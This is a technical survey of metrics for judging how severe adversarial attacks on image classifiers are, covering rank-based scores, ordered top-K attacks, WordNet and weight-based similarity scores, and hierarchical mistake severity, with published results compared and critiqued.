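FDA has a lower fooling rate than plain PGD at both limits, but its NLOR is more than five times as high. Its OLNR is slightly higher at a limit of 8 and much lower at 16. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and 20 steps, where FDA had an NLOR of 517 against 160 for plain cross-entropy, but an OLNR of 609 against 712. FDA's advantage over plain PGD is therefore mainly that its new labels ranked lower before the attack.

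Similar differences appear when an attack transfers to a model that the attacker cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues built perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121. An iterated FGSM attack had nearly the same success rate with the CW loss (76.5 per cent), cross-entropy (75.4 per cent) and their own new loss (75.8 per cent). But the true label fell to a mean rank of 15 with the CW loss, 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with the new loss.

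### Seven attacks on four networks

Mopuri and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They used 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the models classified correctly. They applied seven attacks, with an L∞ perturbation limit of 10, to four networks, all published by 2016. They then computed FR@K at K = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the area under each FR@K curve.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
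|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL (least-likely) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (same for both) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These areas stop at K = 100, so they are not the rescaled mean rank from the formula above. The paper doesn't report how it spaced the seven values of K along the axis, which affects what the area measures. An attack that only swapped the top two classes would score about 0.08 if the points were plotted at equal intervals or on a logarithmic axis. DeepFool's 0.02 suggests a linear axis. There, K = 1 to K = 10 takes up less than a tenth of the width, so the area depends little on the ranks that a user might see.

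It is more informative about deep demotion. If the axis is linear, PGD's 0.83 on GoogLeNet means that FR@K averages 83 per cent over the range. Even if every image counted as a success for every K below 50, FR@50 would have to be at least 66 per cent to reach that average, so PGD pushed the correct label out of the top 50 on at least that share of images.

Mopuri and colleagues also conclude from the table that more sophisticated networks lose less, and they attribute this to dropout and batch normalisation (two techniques that stabilise training). The average over the attacks does fall from left to right, but PGD does better on GoogLeNet than on CaffeNet, and UAP does best on VGG-19. The networks also differ in depth and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either technique.

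### Why DeepFool scores almost nothing

DeepFool's area is low because the attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes. The old class has the highest score until the image reaches the first decision boundary, where another class ties with it. No other class scores higher there, so the old label drops to second when the image crosses. DeepFool slightly overshoots the boundary, so a third class occasionally scores above the old one too. Mopuri and colleagues found no old label below third place in any of the 10,000 images.

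The CW result depends more on the settings. Mopuri and colleagues chose a variant with an average perturbation similar to that of the other attacks. When they raised its learning rate, all their severity scores rose, but learning rates above 0.1 visibly distorted the images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the CW loss gave an OLNR of 350 with a fixed perturbation limit of 16/255, so the area of 0.02 is not a fixed property of the objective.

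Tursynbek and colleagues show how directly an attack's stopping rule determines its score. Their attack, kFool, extends DeepFool to the top k. At each step it finds the direction towards each of the k nearest boundaries, scales these directions to equal length, adds them, and moves the image along the sum. It stops when the true class is no longer in the top k. The table gives FR@5 on two small datasets, with FGSM set to fool the model on about 90 per cent of images.

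| Attack | MNIST, FR@5 | CIFAR-10, FR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 6.2% | 43.7% |
| kFool with k = 3 | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| kFool with k = 5 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The same algorithm goes from almost no success to almost complete success when its goal changes from removing the correct label from the top three to removing it from the top five. The stronger goal also requires only a fairly small perturbation. On ImageNet, kFool's perturbations for k = 5 averaged 0.0061 of the image's norm. That is about 2.5 times the average for DeepFool (0.0024), which removes the correct label only from first place, but less than the average for FGSM (0.0095).

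UAP builds a universal perturbation by adding up DeepFool steps and then uses a fixed budget. On ResNet-18 with an L∞ limit of 10, Tursynbek and colleagues found that UAP changed the predicted label on 77 per cent of images and pushed the old label out of the top three on 66 per cent. DeepFool's steps can therefore push the old label below the top three when the attack continues past the first decision boundary.

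### Putting both kinds of attack on one scale

A single area score ranks DeepFool below FGSM on every network in the table, but DeepFool is designed to find the smallest change that fools the network, while FGSM uses a fixed budget. Mopuri and colleagues state that they did not impose the limit of 10 on DeepFool or CW. A lower limit would not have changed DeepFool's score much, because DeepFool does not use the rest of its budget.

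Scoring the attacks without modifying them can be useful. A team that tests a photo-search service with stored DeepFool images, for example, will want to know that the correct label stays in second or third place on all of them. The table supports that claim about DeepFool's images, but it does not show that the method is incapable of pushing labels lower, or that a model with a low area under DeepFool is robust.

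One fair way to compare attacks is to fix the size of the change. Every attack gets the same images, norm and limit, and a similar amount of computation, and a minimum-change attack has to continue after the label flips. Ganeshan and colleagues come close, since they compare attacks only at equal limits, numbers of steps and step sizes. Raising CW's margin κ also makes the attack continue past the flip, though a small increase may have little effect. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that reads CT scans, the success rate barely changed up to κ ≈ 0.5, because the attack's images already overshot the boundary by more than that.

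The other option is to hold the outcome fixed and compare the size of the change. Tursynbek and colleagues did roughly this on ImageNet, trying to push the true class out of the top five. A top-k version of CW succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images with an average change of 0.0022 of the image's norm, and took about 33 seconds per image. kFool succeeded on 99.8 per cent with an average change of 0.0043, and took 0.68 seconds. A top-k version of PGD succeeded on 99 per cent with an average change of 0.07, about sixteen times kFool's. But PGD is not designed to keep its changes small, so comparing attacks by size puts it at a disadvantage, just as comparing them by damage does to DeepFool.

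Neither option ranks attacks in an order that holds at every perturbation budget. FDA does better than plain PGD on OLNR at one budget and worse at another, so comparing even fixed-budget attacks at a single budget can mislead. Plotting mean rank against perturbation size would show where the attacks' curves cross. A minimum-change attack would appear on the same plot as the point where the curve leaves rank 1.

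### What averages over ranks leave out

Ganeshan and colleagues report OLNR and NLOR only over the images that the attack fools, so a stronger attack can score lower. For example, one attack might flip 100 images and send each old label to rank 200. A second attack does the same and also flips another 100 images by swapping their top two classes. The second attack's OLNR is 101, about half the first's, although it did at least as much damage on every image.

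The effect appears in the published figures for the adversarially trained network at a limit of 8, where FDA's OLNR is 81.7 and plain PGD's is 77.6. If the published averages cover exactly the flipped images, counting each unflipped image as rank 1 lowers the means to 65.6 for FDA and 66.1 for PGD. Both gaps are trivial, but the order reverses. The area and the interest class rank avoid the problem because they include every image.

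A mean rank also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Suppose one attack swaps the top two classes on 90 images and sends the old label to rank 1,000 on ten others, while another sends the old label to rank 50 on all 100. The first has an OLNR of 102 and the second an OLNR of 50, but the first removes the old label from the top ten on only 10 per cent of images, while the second does so on all of them. The area over the full range is also a mean rank, so it has the same weakness. Reporting the median, or FR@K at a few chosen depths, would show this difference.

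Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable. When Zhang and colleagues transferred an attack from ResNet-50 to a smaller network, the true label's mean rank was 8.2 on CIFAR-10 and 48.3 on CIFAR-100. Rescaling these ranks to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.48, which reverses the order. Neither the raw nor the rescaled ranks show which dataset had the more serious errors.

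An attack can also aim to push the true class down the ranking. Zhang and colleagues' loss, relative cross-entropy, is the cross-entropy of the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. This simplifies to the mean of all the logits minus the logit of the true class, so maximising it lowers the true class relative to every other class equally. Against ResNet-50 itself, relative cross-entropy moved the true class to last place out of 1,000 on every image, while plain cross-entropy moved it to a mean rank of 753. Both had a success rate of 100 per cent. Despite the perfect demotion score, relative cross-entropy's new labels were almost arbitrary, with a mean rank before the attack of 571, compared with 501 for a random draw.

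Pushing the true label far down the ranking may still help an attacker in practice. After Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the attacked images, the true label's mean rank recovered to 33 for the CW loss, 71 for cross-entropy and 201 for their own loss. The attacks that had pushed the label down furthest also left it lowest after the noise. Rank is therefore a reasonable measure of an attack's strength, though strength is only one part of severity.

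### Ranks and meanings

A class can fall many ranks and still have only closely related classes above it. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so "beagle" could drop to rank 130 while every class above it is another canine. FR@100 would count this as a success and OLNR would be 130, though the model would still rank a canine first. In the six-class example, the Truck case has the lowest OLNR possible for a flip but the strangest new label.

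NLOR does better in that example because the model happened to rank truck low on the clean image. Real rankings can mix similar and unrelated classes. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) lists the top twenty classes that a vision transformer gave for a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. "Frilled lizard" came second, but "shovel" was third and "reel" fourth, ahead of "common iguana" in fifth, "green lizard" in 17th and "American chameleon" in 20th. Changing the label to "shovel" would have an NLOR of 3 and changing it to "American chameleon" an NLOR of 20, so by that score the chameleon is a much worse mistake, even though it is also a lizard.

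Another example suggests that the first few places are more meaningful than the rest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) lists the top thirty classes from four models for a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird. Three of the models have the same five shorebirds in their top five, and the fourth has four of them plus "breakwater". After that the lists diverge. ResNet-50 ranks "grey whale" sixth, and DenseNet-121 ranks "academic gown" eighth. Two photographs are a small sample, but they show why a difference between an NLOR of 2 and one of 50 may mean more than a difference between 400 and 600. If the top class has a probability of 0.9, the other 999 average about 0.0001 each, so tiny changes can reorder hundreds of them.

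Mopuri and colleagues' other two scores, which the next section covers, therefore compare the old and new labels by meaning and by appearance.

### Attacks that set the whole top K

Some attackers may want to control more than one place in the list. An ordered top-K attack picks K wrong classes t_1, …, t_K in advance and looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model rank exactly those classes first, in that order:

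minimise ‖δ‖ subject to z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > … > z_{t_K} > z_j for every other class j

where z are the logits of the attacked image. The true class is not among the targets, so a successful attack always leaves it at rank K + 1 or lower. Success thus guarantees a certain level of demotion. The NLOR depends on the choice of t_1.

*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced the problem and tested it with up to five targets (K = 5). Its method constructs a probability distribution with the desired order, then searches for a small perturbation that brings the model's output close to it. According to Paniagua and colleagues, this often fails completely above K = 10. Their QuadAttacK reached K = 20 by first finding a set of internal features that would produce the required order, then changing the image to move its features towards them.

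The 2025 paper goes up to K = 30 with RisingAttacK, which works on the image directly. It approximates each logit as a linear function of the pixels around the current image, which turns the ordering conditions into linear constraints. It then solves for a small change that satisfies them and repeats the process from the changed image. In tests on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, RisingAttacK consistently outperformed QuadAttacK on a score that combines success rate with perturbation size. All four architectures date from 2021 or earlier, so the result does not show how newer classifiers would fare.

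The case for such attacks is partly that they may be hard to notice. QuadAttacK describes a hypothetical tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment could replace "very high" with the sequence "moderate, low, minimal", which might escape notice because it looks more coherent than "low, very high, minimal". The scenario is plausible, but the paper's examples use randomly chosen targets such as "sea cucumber, barrow, odometer", which would look odd to anyone who saw the list. The 2025 paper adds that regulators need tests of the whole ranking, and cites US guidance from March 2025 that discusses selecting the top K items under differential privacy. That guidance is about protecting personal data, so it is weak support for a claim about adversarial images.

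"Top-5 success" can also mean that the target class appears among the model's five highest-ranked classes. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses this definition for transferred targeted attacks because top-1 success was low for every method it compared. A larger K makes success easier under this definition but harder under FR@K. An attack could succeed under this definition with the correct label still in first place, which would count as a failure in the ordinary fooling rate.

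## Semantic and visual distance between the old and new labels

Rank scores can count "shovel" as a milder mistake than "American chameleon" for a photograph of a lizard, because they use only the order in which the model lists its classes. Mopuri and colleagues proposed two scores that compare the old and new labels directly. QI-Wup measures how far apart the labels are in WordNet, and QI-Vis measures how far apart they are in the model's weights. Each score converts the distance for each image to a yes or no, then averages these results over the images.

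### Distance in WordNet

All nouns in WordNet descend from a single root, "entity". Wu-Palmer similarity compares the depth of two meanings with the depth of the most specific ancestor they share:

Wup(a, b) = 2 · depth(lowest common ancestor) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

The root has depth 1. The score is 1 if a and b are the same and falls as their shared ancestor becomes more general. Dog and cat, for example, are closely related. Both are at depth 14 and their lowest common ancestor, "carnivore", is at depth 12, so their similarity is 24/28, or 0.857. *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for the Python language-processing library NLTK, gives the same value.

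*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full WordNet paths of three ImageNet classes, which provide an example of a semantically distant pair. The table gives the similarities calculated from these paths.

| Pair of classes | Their depths | Lowest common ancestor (depth) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever and garbage truck | 18 and 12 | whole (4) | 0.27 |
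| Garbage truck and coral reef | 12 and 8 | object (3) | 0.30 |
| Golden retriever and coral reef | 18 and 8 | object (3) | 0.23 |

The most specific category that includes both the retriever and the truck is "whole", at depth 4, so their similarity is 2 × 4 / (18 + 12), or 0.27. If the new label were instead another breed of retriever at depth 18, the shared category would be at depth 17 and the similarity would be 2 × 17 / (18 + 18), or 0.94.

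Some meanings in WordNet have more than one parent, so their depth depends on the path taken to the root. A dog is both a canine and a domestic animal, and its depth is 14 by the first path but 9 by the second. Using 9 for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 12 for their common ancestor "carnivore" would give a Wu-Palmer similarity of 24/23, which is above 1. NLTK avoids this by using the longest path to the root when the common ancestor has several. According to its documentation, NLTK's scores do not always match those of an older Perl program, so anyone publishing a Wu-Palmer result should name the software they used.

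### QI-Wup and its two factors

QI-Wup, short for Quantized Inverse Wup, counts a flip only if the two labels are less similar than a threshold T:

QI-Wup = 1 if Wup(pre-attack label, post-attack label) < T, and 0 otherwise

Mopuri and colleagues set the similarity threshold T to 0.7 because 95 per cent of the similarities between ImageNet's 1,000 classes fall below that value. A change from retriever to truck scores 1, while one from dog to cat scores 0. They call the average score over all tested images the "mean semantic confusion".

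An image that keeps its label has a similarity of 1 with itself, so it always scores 0. The average is therefore the number of severe flips divided by the number of images, which splits into two factors:

mean QI-Wup = (flips / images) × (severe flips / flips) = fooling rate × share of flips that are severe

This is the damage formula from earlier in the report, with each flip's severity set to 0 or 1. An attack that flips the labels of 99 per cent of images, with 20 per cent of those flips severe, scores 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198. One that flips 60 per cent, with half of those flips severe, scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The second attack does more semantic damage despite its much lower fooling rate.

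The product of fooling rate and severity doesn't show how much each factor contributed. A score of 0.30 could come from an attack that flips 30% of images and always causes a severe error when it does, or from one that flips every image but causes a severe error on only 30% of them. In the first case a defender needs to find the vulnerable images, while in the second every image is vulnerable. Similarly, a defence that halves the score might have prevented half the flips, or it might have prevented none and only moved some of them to related classes.

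The severe share is calculated only from the flips, so it is imprecise when an attack causes few of them. If an attack flips 50 images and 25 of the flips are severe, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Reporting the fooling rate, the severe share and the number of flips together removes the ambiguity.

Mopuri and colleagues also sketch a version for targeted attacks, which compares the new label with the target instead of the old label. It is meant to give credit for near misses, such as producing "foxhound" when the target was "beagle". But their printed formula gives a 1 when the new label is far from the target, so it counts failures, and anyone who uses it has to invert it.

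### Which attacks do the most semantic damage

In the previous section's experiment with seven attacks on four networks, DeepFool and CW generally did the least semantic damage. This agrees with their near-zero demotion scores, since both attacks usually change the label to the model's second choice, which is usually a related class.

The two universal perturbations, UAP and GD-UAP, consistently did more damage than the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. Of these per-image attacks, the least-likely-class attack did the most damage, as its objective would suggest. PGD and plain FGSM did much more damage than DeepFool.

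Some of these differences can be interpreted without dividing by the fooling rate. If one attack flips fewer images than another but has a higher mean QI-Wup, a larger share of its flips must be severe. Mopuri and colleagues make this point about FGSM, which has a low fooling rate but causes comparatively severe errors. It probably applies to universal perturbations too. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced them and reported that a single pattern within an L∞ limit of 10 flipped 78.9 per cent of validation images for GoogLeNet and 77.8 per cent for VGG-19, whereas DeepFool flips nearly all images.

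### Sink classes

UAP adds the same pattern to every image, yet it causes the most distant errors. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the sink classes mentioned earlier. Under UAP, GoogLeNet's new labels covered only 17 per cent of the classes. If images of a beagle, a teapot and a church are all given labels from the same few classes, most of the new labels will be far from the original ones.

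Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already observed this effect and called the favoured labels "dominant labels". They drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if most images of class i received label j once perturbed. The graph consisted of separate parts, and within each part nearly all the arrows led to one label. They had not programmed the algorithm to prefer any label. They suggested that the dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a fixed perturbation is likely to move an image into one of them.

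Later work suggests, more specifically, that the network responds to features in the perturbation itself. *FG-UAP* (2022) fed each network the perturbation without a photograph, and the network gave it the same class that it gave most often to the attacked photographs. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examined universal perturbations built to produce a chosen label. Adding one to an image sharply lowered the entropy of the model's intermediate layers, a measure of how uncertain the classification is at that stage. The paper attributes this to the perturbation's features and cites an earlier finding that the original image behaves like noise by comparison.

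Universal perturbations may therefore have a high QI-Wup more because their new labels are unrelated to the image than because they are good at causing severe errors. Since 95 per cent of class pairs fall below the 0.7 threshold, a label drawn at random would count as severe about 95 per cent of the time. An attack with UAP's fooling rate on GoogLeNet and randomly drawn new labels would score about 0.789 × 0.95 = 0.75 without targeting distant classes.

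The score would also depend on which class was the sink. If the sink were a dog class, flips from other canine classes, which make up 13 per cent of all classes, would count as mild. If the sink had few related classes in ImageNet, nearly all flips would count as severe, even though the perturbation would be no stronger.

The original image still has some influence on the new label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a study on the small VOC2012 photograph collection, found dominant labels but also strong links between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog. The confusion between dog breeds under universal perturbations, mentioned earlier, is consistent with this. Shuffling the post-attack labels among the flipped images and recomputing the severe share could separate the image's influence from that of the dominant labels. If the share hardly changes, the new labels carry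 almost no information about the images.

A single faint pattern that overrides the content of four photographs in five is a strong attack by any ordinary standard, and a wildly wrong label is just as bad for the user when the attacker did not choose it. But a high score that comes from sink classes does not show that the attacker can produce a particular harmful error. Sink classes may also make the attack easier to notice, since a system that suddenly gives the same few labels to everything looks broken.

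### Distance in the model's own weights

WordNet has no record of what things look like, and asking people to compare the appearance of 1,000 classes in pairs would mean about half a million judgements. QI-Vis therefore takes its similarities from the classifier. The last layer multiplies a vector of image features, h, by one weight vector per class, so the score for class i is W_i · h plus a constant. The score is high when the features point in the same direction as W_i, which makes W_i a kind of template for the class. The visual similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

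Vis(i, j) = W_i · W_j / (‖W_i‖ ‖W_j‖)

QI-Vis is 1 if this similarity is below 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its average over images follows the same product rule, with "severe" now meaning visually distant.

The two thresholds have very different values because the two similarity measures are distributed differently. Half of the Wu-Palmer similarities between ImageNet classes are above 0.4, since nearly everything in ImageNet is at least a physical object. GoogLeNet's cosine similarities range from about −0.25 to 1, and 95 per cent of them are below 0.1. Both thresholds are at the 95th percentile, so a flip counts as mild under either measure only if the old and new labels are among the closest 5 per cent of class pairs.

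The differences between attacks on QI-Vis are similar to those on QI-Wup. Universal perturbations caused more visual confusion than the image-specific attacks. The least-likely-class attack also caused a good deal of confusion, and FGSM and PGD caused far more than DeepFool and CW.

### Where meaning and appearance disagree

The two scores can rate the same flip differently. In one example from Mopuri and colleagues, DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's label between brain coral, a sea animal with a grooved and rounded surface, and jackfruit, a large knobbly fruit. The labels have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.46, so QI-Wup counts the flip as severe. Their visual similarity is 0.23, more than twice the threshold, so QI-Vis counts it as mild. The scores also differ on a second flip in the same set, which has a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.35 and a visual similarity of 0.17. In both cases the new label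 had ranked second before the attack.

A yurt and an alp have a visual similarity of 0.137, again above the threshold. In WordNet, a yurt is an artifact and an alp is a natural elevation, and their closest shared category is "object", at depth 3. Artifact and natural elevation are both at depth 5, so the yurt and alp classes are at depth 6 or deeper. Their WordNet similarity is therefore at most 0.5, which makes the flip severe by QI-Wup. The two classes look alike partly because of the landscape in the yurt photographs and partly because the tent is shaped a little like a mountain. Mixing bowl and eggnog, whose photographs both show a container, have a visual similarity of 0.25.

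"Visual" similarity therefore includes whatever tends to appear in the same photographs. Filus and colleagues found more cases in newer architectures that they trained on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. EfficientNetV2's template for "coral reef" was similar to those for "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, and "bolete", a mushroom that grows in coral-like clumps. MaxViT linked "robin" with "stage", which Filus and colleagues attributed to similar backgrounds and to instruments that look like branches.

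Networks trained only on labelled photographs mostly place related things together, though less consistently than WordNet does. Filus and colleagues connected each network's most similar classes in a graph and averaged the WordNet depth of the linked classes' common ancestors. Without any prior grouping of classes, the average was between 7.08 and 7.64 for the eight networks, compared with about 8.5 for graphs built from WordNet similarity itself. For comparison, "animal" is at depth 7 on the golden retriever's path, and "wheeled vehicle" is at depth 8 on the garbage truck's.

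The disagreement matters more when the scores are used to rank models. Of the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues attacked, ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup, followed by GoogLeNet, but it also had the highest QI-Vis. GoogLeNet had the lowest QI-Vis, followed by VGG-19. Someone looking for the model with the mildest errors would therefore choose ResNet-152 based on QI-Wup but GoogLeNet based on QI-Vis.

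For a given model and attack, both scores use the same flips and the same fooling rate, so by the product rule the reversal must come from the severe shares. ResNet-152's new labels tend to be close to the old ones in WordNet but far from them in the network's own weights. This could be a real property of the network or a side effect of applying one threshold to four sets of weights. A threshold of 0.1 may cut off more than 95 per cent of the pairs in one network and fewer in another.

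Mopuri and colleagues found that the variance of each class similarity across the four networks averages only 0.0006, but this is a standard deviation of about 0.024, a quarter of the threshold. A pair of classes with a cosine of 0.09 in one network could easily have 0.11 in another, so the same flip would be severe in the first network but mild in the second. Setting the threshold at each network's own 95th percentile would remove this doubt. Until someone does so, ResNet-152's last place on QI-Vis is hard to interpret.

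### Uneven depth

Wu-Palmer similarity treats every level of WordNet as an equal step, but WordNet divides some subjects much more finely than others. For example, a golden retriever lies at depth 18 and a coral reef at depth 8. When both classes lie at the same depth, that depth affects how general their shared ancestor can be before QI-Wup counts a flip as severe.

| Old label | Depth | Most general ancestor that still counts as mild | Levels up |
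|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 18 | canine (13) | 5 |
| Garbage truck | 12 | self-propelled vehicle (9) | 3 |
| Coral reef | 8 | ridge (6) | 2 |

QI-Wup is most lenient where WordNet has the most detail. Two canines at depth 18 have a similarity of at least 26/36, or 0.72, so almost every flip from one canine to another counts as mild. Only about 25,000 of ImageNet's 499,500 class pairs reach the threshold for a mild flip. The 130 canine classes are 13 per cent of all classes, but they form 8,385 pairs, about a third of those that reach the threshold. QI-Wup treats dog breeds as its designers intended, partly because the breeds influenced the threshold.

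Near the threshold, the result can depend on details of WordNet's hierarchy that have nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose the label changes from golden retriever to a carnivore that is not a canine. If WordNet places the new class at depth 16, the similarity is 24/34, or 0.706, and the flip is mild. One more intermediate category would put the class at depth 17, lower the similarity to 0.686, and make the flip severe.

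The scores are even less informative for distant classes. The retriever shares only "whole" with any man-made object, so its similarity to an object at depth d is 8/(18 + d). All artifacts at the same depth therefore tie, and the "least similar" artifact is the one classified in the most detail in WordNet. The garbage truck and the coral reef score 0.30, higher than the retriever and the truck at 0.27, although the truck and the reef have a more general common ancestor. Filus and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, for common ancestors above depth 5, depth has no relation to how similar two concepts are.

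### What a yes or a no leaves out

The threshold ignores differences in similarity within the severe and non-severe groups. A change from retriever to truck counts the same as a change between classes with a similarity of 0.69. As a result, the severe share can rank two attacks in the opposite order from the average distance, where distance is one minus similarity. If all of attack A's flips have a similarity of 0.65, its severe share is 100 per cent and its average distance is 0.35. If half of attack B's flips have a similarity of 0.75 and half have 0.2, its severe share is 50 per cent and its average distance is 0.525.

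Averaging the thresholded score, QI-Wup, over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the graded distance. For a flip with similarity s, QI-Wup is 0 at every threshold up to s and 1 above it, so the average is 1 − s. At a threshold of 1, mean QI-Wup equals the fooling rate because every changed label counts, as long as no two classes have a similarity of exactly 1. A plot of mean QI-Wup against the threshold would show the fooling rate at one end, the score at the chosen cut-off in between, and the graded average as the area under the curve.

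Mopuri and colleagues plotted part of this curve for VGG-19. At low thresholds, hardly any flips counted and the attacks were indistinguishable, but small differences appeared at higher thresholds. They argue that the right threshold depends on the deployment, since some confusions are acceptable in a household product but not in a military one. The 95th percentile has no such justification. It depends on which classes the dataset contains, and with ten classes, only two or three of the 45 pairs would count as mild.

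A threshold may still be better than a graded average if Wu-Palmer scores for distant pairs are mostly noise, because it keeps that noise out of the result. A sensible compromise is to report the severe share at several thresholds, all high enough that they don't separate one distant pair from another.

### Judging a model by its own weights

A more basic problem with QI-Vis is that its standard of similarity comes from the model under test. If a network has learned that robins resemble stages, QI-Vis will treat confusing them as a minor error. A network with badly organised classes could therefore score well.

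The geometry of the last layer makes the agreement partly automatic. Suppose all templates have equal length, the constants are zero, and an image's features h point exactly along the template of its class. The distance from h to the boundary with class k is then

‖h‖ · √((1 − cos) / 2)

where cos is the visual similarity of the two classes. The nearest boundary is always the one with the most similar class. In this idealised setting a minimum-change attack on the features could not produce anything but the mildest possible flip by QI-Vis. Real attacks change pixels and real features do not line up so neatly, but DeepFool's low score is at least partly built into the measure.

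The cosine similarities between class templates can change without changing the model's predictions. Adding the same vector u to every template shifts every class score by u · h, and softmax cancels a shift that all classes share, so the model gives exactly the same probabilities for every image, attacked or clean. But two templates of length 1 at right angles, which have a similarity of 0, have a similarity of 0.5 after adding a u of length 1 at right angles to both. With a large enough u, all similarities exceed 0.1 and QI-Vis is zero for every attack.

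Ordinary training leaves the average template close to zero, so the four published networks are probably not much affected. Still, a measure of severity should not depend on a quantity that has no influence on the model's answers. Subtracting the average template from each template before computing the cosines would remove this dependence. The measure would still be circular unless the similarities came from outside the model.

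*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) offers three distances between classes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The first is the average pixel distance between training images of the two classes, which the paper describes as a poor guide to visual similarity. The second uses DreamSim, a model tuned to approximate human judgements of visual similarity. The third is the length of the WordNet path between the classes. The paper notes that DreamSim may not reflect the class hierarchy, but this matters little for a purely visual measure. Replacing the cosines in QI-Vis with DreamSim distances would hold all models to the same standard.

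### Severity averaged over mistakes

Research on ordinary classification errors already had a graded measure, with no threshold, before QI-Wup was introduced. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller et al., 2019) defines the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes. Height counts levels up from the bottom of the tree, so a higher ancestor means a worse mistake. The paper averages this height over misclassified images only.

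The ImageNet contest organisers dropped hierarchical error because, averaged over all images, it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error. From 2012 they used only top-5 error. Bertinetto and colleagues' results show why the rankings agree. They trained a ResNet-18 on 608 ImageNet classes, arranged in a tree of height 13, with standard cross-entropy and with several methods that use the tree. Among these methods, hierarchical cross-entropy penalises errors more if they occur near the root, soft labels give related classes part of the credit during training, and an earlier method by Barz and Denzler places related classes close together on a sphere.

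| Training method | Top-1 error | Mean height, mistakes only | Mean height, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy (α = 0.5) | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels (β = 5) | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Barz and Denzler | 41.53% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

A correct answer has a height of 0, so the last column is the product of the other two, just as mean QI-Wup is the product of the fooling rate and the severe share. For cross-entropy, 0.3158 × 6.97 is 2.20. The error rates in the table differ by almost a third and the severities by only 6 per cent, so the product follows the error rate and hides the difference in severity. Standard training makes the fewest mistakes of the four, but the averages over mistakes show that its mistakes are the most severe on average.

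The average over mistakes can mislead in the opposite direction. Hierarchical cross-entropy made 5.66 percentage points more mistakes than standard training, and the mean height over all images rose by 0.25. Keeping all the old mistakes and adding new ones with an average height of about 4.4 would give the same result, so the lower average over mistakes need not mean that any serious mistake went away. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* raised this objection to such methods. As with QI-Wup, a reader needs both factors.

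Attacks differ in severity far more than these training methods do. In Ganeshan and colleagues' test, CW and plain PGD had almost the same fooling rate, but PGD's new labels had been four times as far down the classifier's ranking before the attack. The contest organisers' reason for dropping hierarchical error therefore doesn't apply to comparisons of attacks.

Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading the height measure on a logarithmic scale, because the number of classes below an ancestor grows exponentially with its height. In a tree that splits in two at every level, an ancestor at height 2 has 4 classes below it, one at height 7 has 128 and one at height 12 has 4,096. Averaging the heights ignores this growth, so two mistakes of height 7 have the same average as one of height 2 and one of height 12, although the height-12 mistake confuses classes that are much less alike.

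WordNet's uneven detail also affects height, but in the opposite direction. Mistakes involving dogs can score as the most severe by height, although they score as the mildest by Wu-Palmer similarity. "Canine" lies five levels above "golden retriever", so confusing the retriever with a wolf has a height of at least 5. "Ridge" lies only two levels above "coral reef".

Any tree has to bear some relation to what the images show. When Bertinetto and colleagues repeated the training on a set of animal and plant photographs with a randomly rearranged tree, the networks' mistakes were far more severe, as measured by that tree, than they had been with the real one. They conclude that networks tend to respond similarly to related classes because those classes share features. If a company writes its own tree of acceptable confusions, its model may therefore be unable to learn it.

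### Graded distances in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on ordinary errors report the two factors separately. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports accuracy, mean severity over mistakes and mean severity over all images for CLIP with different sets of text prompts. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, one set of prompts gave an accuracy of 75.63 per cent, with a mean severity of 1.51 over mistakes and 0.37 over all images. Another gave an accuracy of 76.92 per cent, with severities of 1.70 and 0.39. The more accurate version had a slightly higher mean severity over all images, so the product of error rate and severity per mistake does not always follow the error rate.

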